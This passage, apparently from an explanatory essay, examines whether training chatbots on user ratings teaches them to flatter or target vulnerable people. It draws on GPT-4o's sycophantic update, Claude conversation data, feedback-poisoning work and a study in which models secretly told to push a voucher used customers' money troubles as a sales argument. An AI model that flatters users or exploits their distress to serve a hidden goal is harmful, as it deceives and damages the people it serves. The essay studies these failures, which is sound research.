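Real evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critics don't dispute that. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models, because competent developers would try to give a model the text it has to answer questions about. It may be better evidence about tasks where nobody can easily check the answer. The criticism also weakens the support for the simulations, since Williams and colleagues had cited this experiment with real people as making their own results more credible.

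### Was GPT-4o's flattery targeted?

The clearest case of a widely used chatbot going wrong after training on users' ratings is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

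The available evidence points to a broad effect. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were neither gullible nor in distress, felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. A model like the one in the 2% simulation would have seemed normal to them. OpenAI also describes the change as noticeable and doesn't limit it to any kind of user.

Some users may still have received much worse replies than others. The update included changes to memory, and OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general increase. Someone whose stored notes showed a strong belief in a conspiracy theory might have received more validation than someone who only asked for recipes. OpenAI could test this by comparing the old and new versions' replies to users with different notes, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

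If a small group of users gave most of the thumbs-ups to flattering replies, training could also have made the model flatter everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrates a deliberate version, in which a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users puts false information into a model's answers to other people. In such cases a few evaluators strongly influence training, but the model doesn't single them out.

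### Real ratings and stored profiles

Anthropic's data on Claude conversations comes closest to testing the same incentive with real users. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement. They gave far fewer to conversations in which they had acted on its advice in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Many of the people who had acted on the advice expressed regret, while most of those with false beliefs kept them, and users can't mark an answer down for harm they haven't noticed by the time they rate it.

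This is a good reason to worry about training directly on thumbs-ups, but it doesn't show that such training has taught Claude to target anyone. The ratings also covered whole conversations instead of single replies.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor replies that take over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to do this, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share that took over the user's judgment. A reward model trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness therefore seems safer than users' raw thumbs-up ratings, though it didn't reliably discourage the problem. The result is also an average over all the prompts, so a reward model could favor such replies for some kinds of user and penalize them for others without changing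 it.

Other researchers have looked at whether models adapt to what they know about a user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* linked stored profiles to more agreement, except in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles. The same study also found that models reflect a user's viewpoint more only if they can work out what it is, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Both results fit the idea that targeting depends on recognizing the user. But a model that agrees more with everyone whose profile it has isn't necessarily exploiting the most susceptible.

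### Where current models stand

Many recent models will exploit a customer's distress or money problems if a company tells them to push a product. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models from five families, including GPT and Gemini but not Claude. They first asked each model which of two options it would recommend, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant had always recommended the refund, but when it was told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to choose the voucher.

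To measure targeting, the researchers paired each message with a near-identical one. In one version the customer wrote that money was extremely tight, and in the other that money wasn't an issue. The researchers then measured how much more the secret goal increased exploitation of the first statement than of the second.

| Models | Extra exploitation of distress | Extra exploitation of money problems |
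| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine open models, average | 6.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 19.4 points | 21.6 points |

Of the 15 models, 12 exploited distress or money problems in this way. But the open models were less likely to exploit customers who said they didn't understand the subject than customers who said they understood it, and having nobody to talk to made no clear difference.

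OpenAI's newer models did better. GPT-5.4-mini promoted the secret goal in 31% of its replies, but it did so less often with users who had money problems than with users who didn't. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the goal. Developers can apparently prevent this behavior, at least when the instruction is this direct.

The experiment shows that many models can already turn a single sentence about someone's troubles into a sales argument, so training that rewarded this would only need to make them do it more often. It doesn't show that training on ratings produces targeting, because the models were following an instruction. It also measured what the models wrote, not whether customers would have been persuaded.

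To test for targeting on real users, developers would have to train a chatbot on their ratings and watch whether it harms the vulnerable ones. Williams and colleagues say this would be expensive and might be unethical. Developers could instead give Jiang and colleagues' paired messages to a model before and after training it on real ratings, so that no vulnerable person would have to talk to it. If harmful replies increased more for customers who say they are anxious than for those who say they are calm, training would have taught the model to single out the anxious ones. The favorite-color result suggests that the pairs should also include details that seem unrelated to vulnerability.
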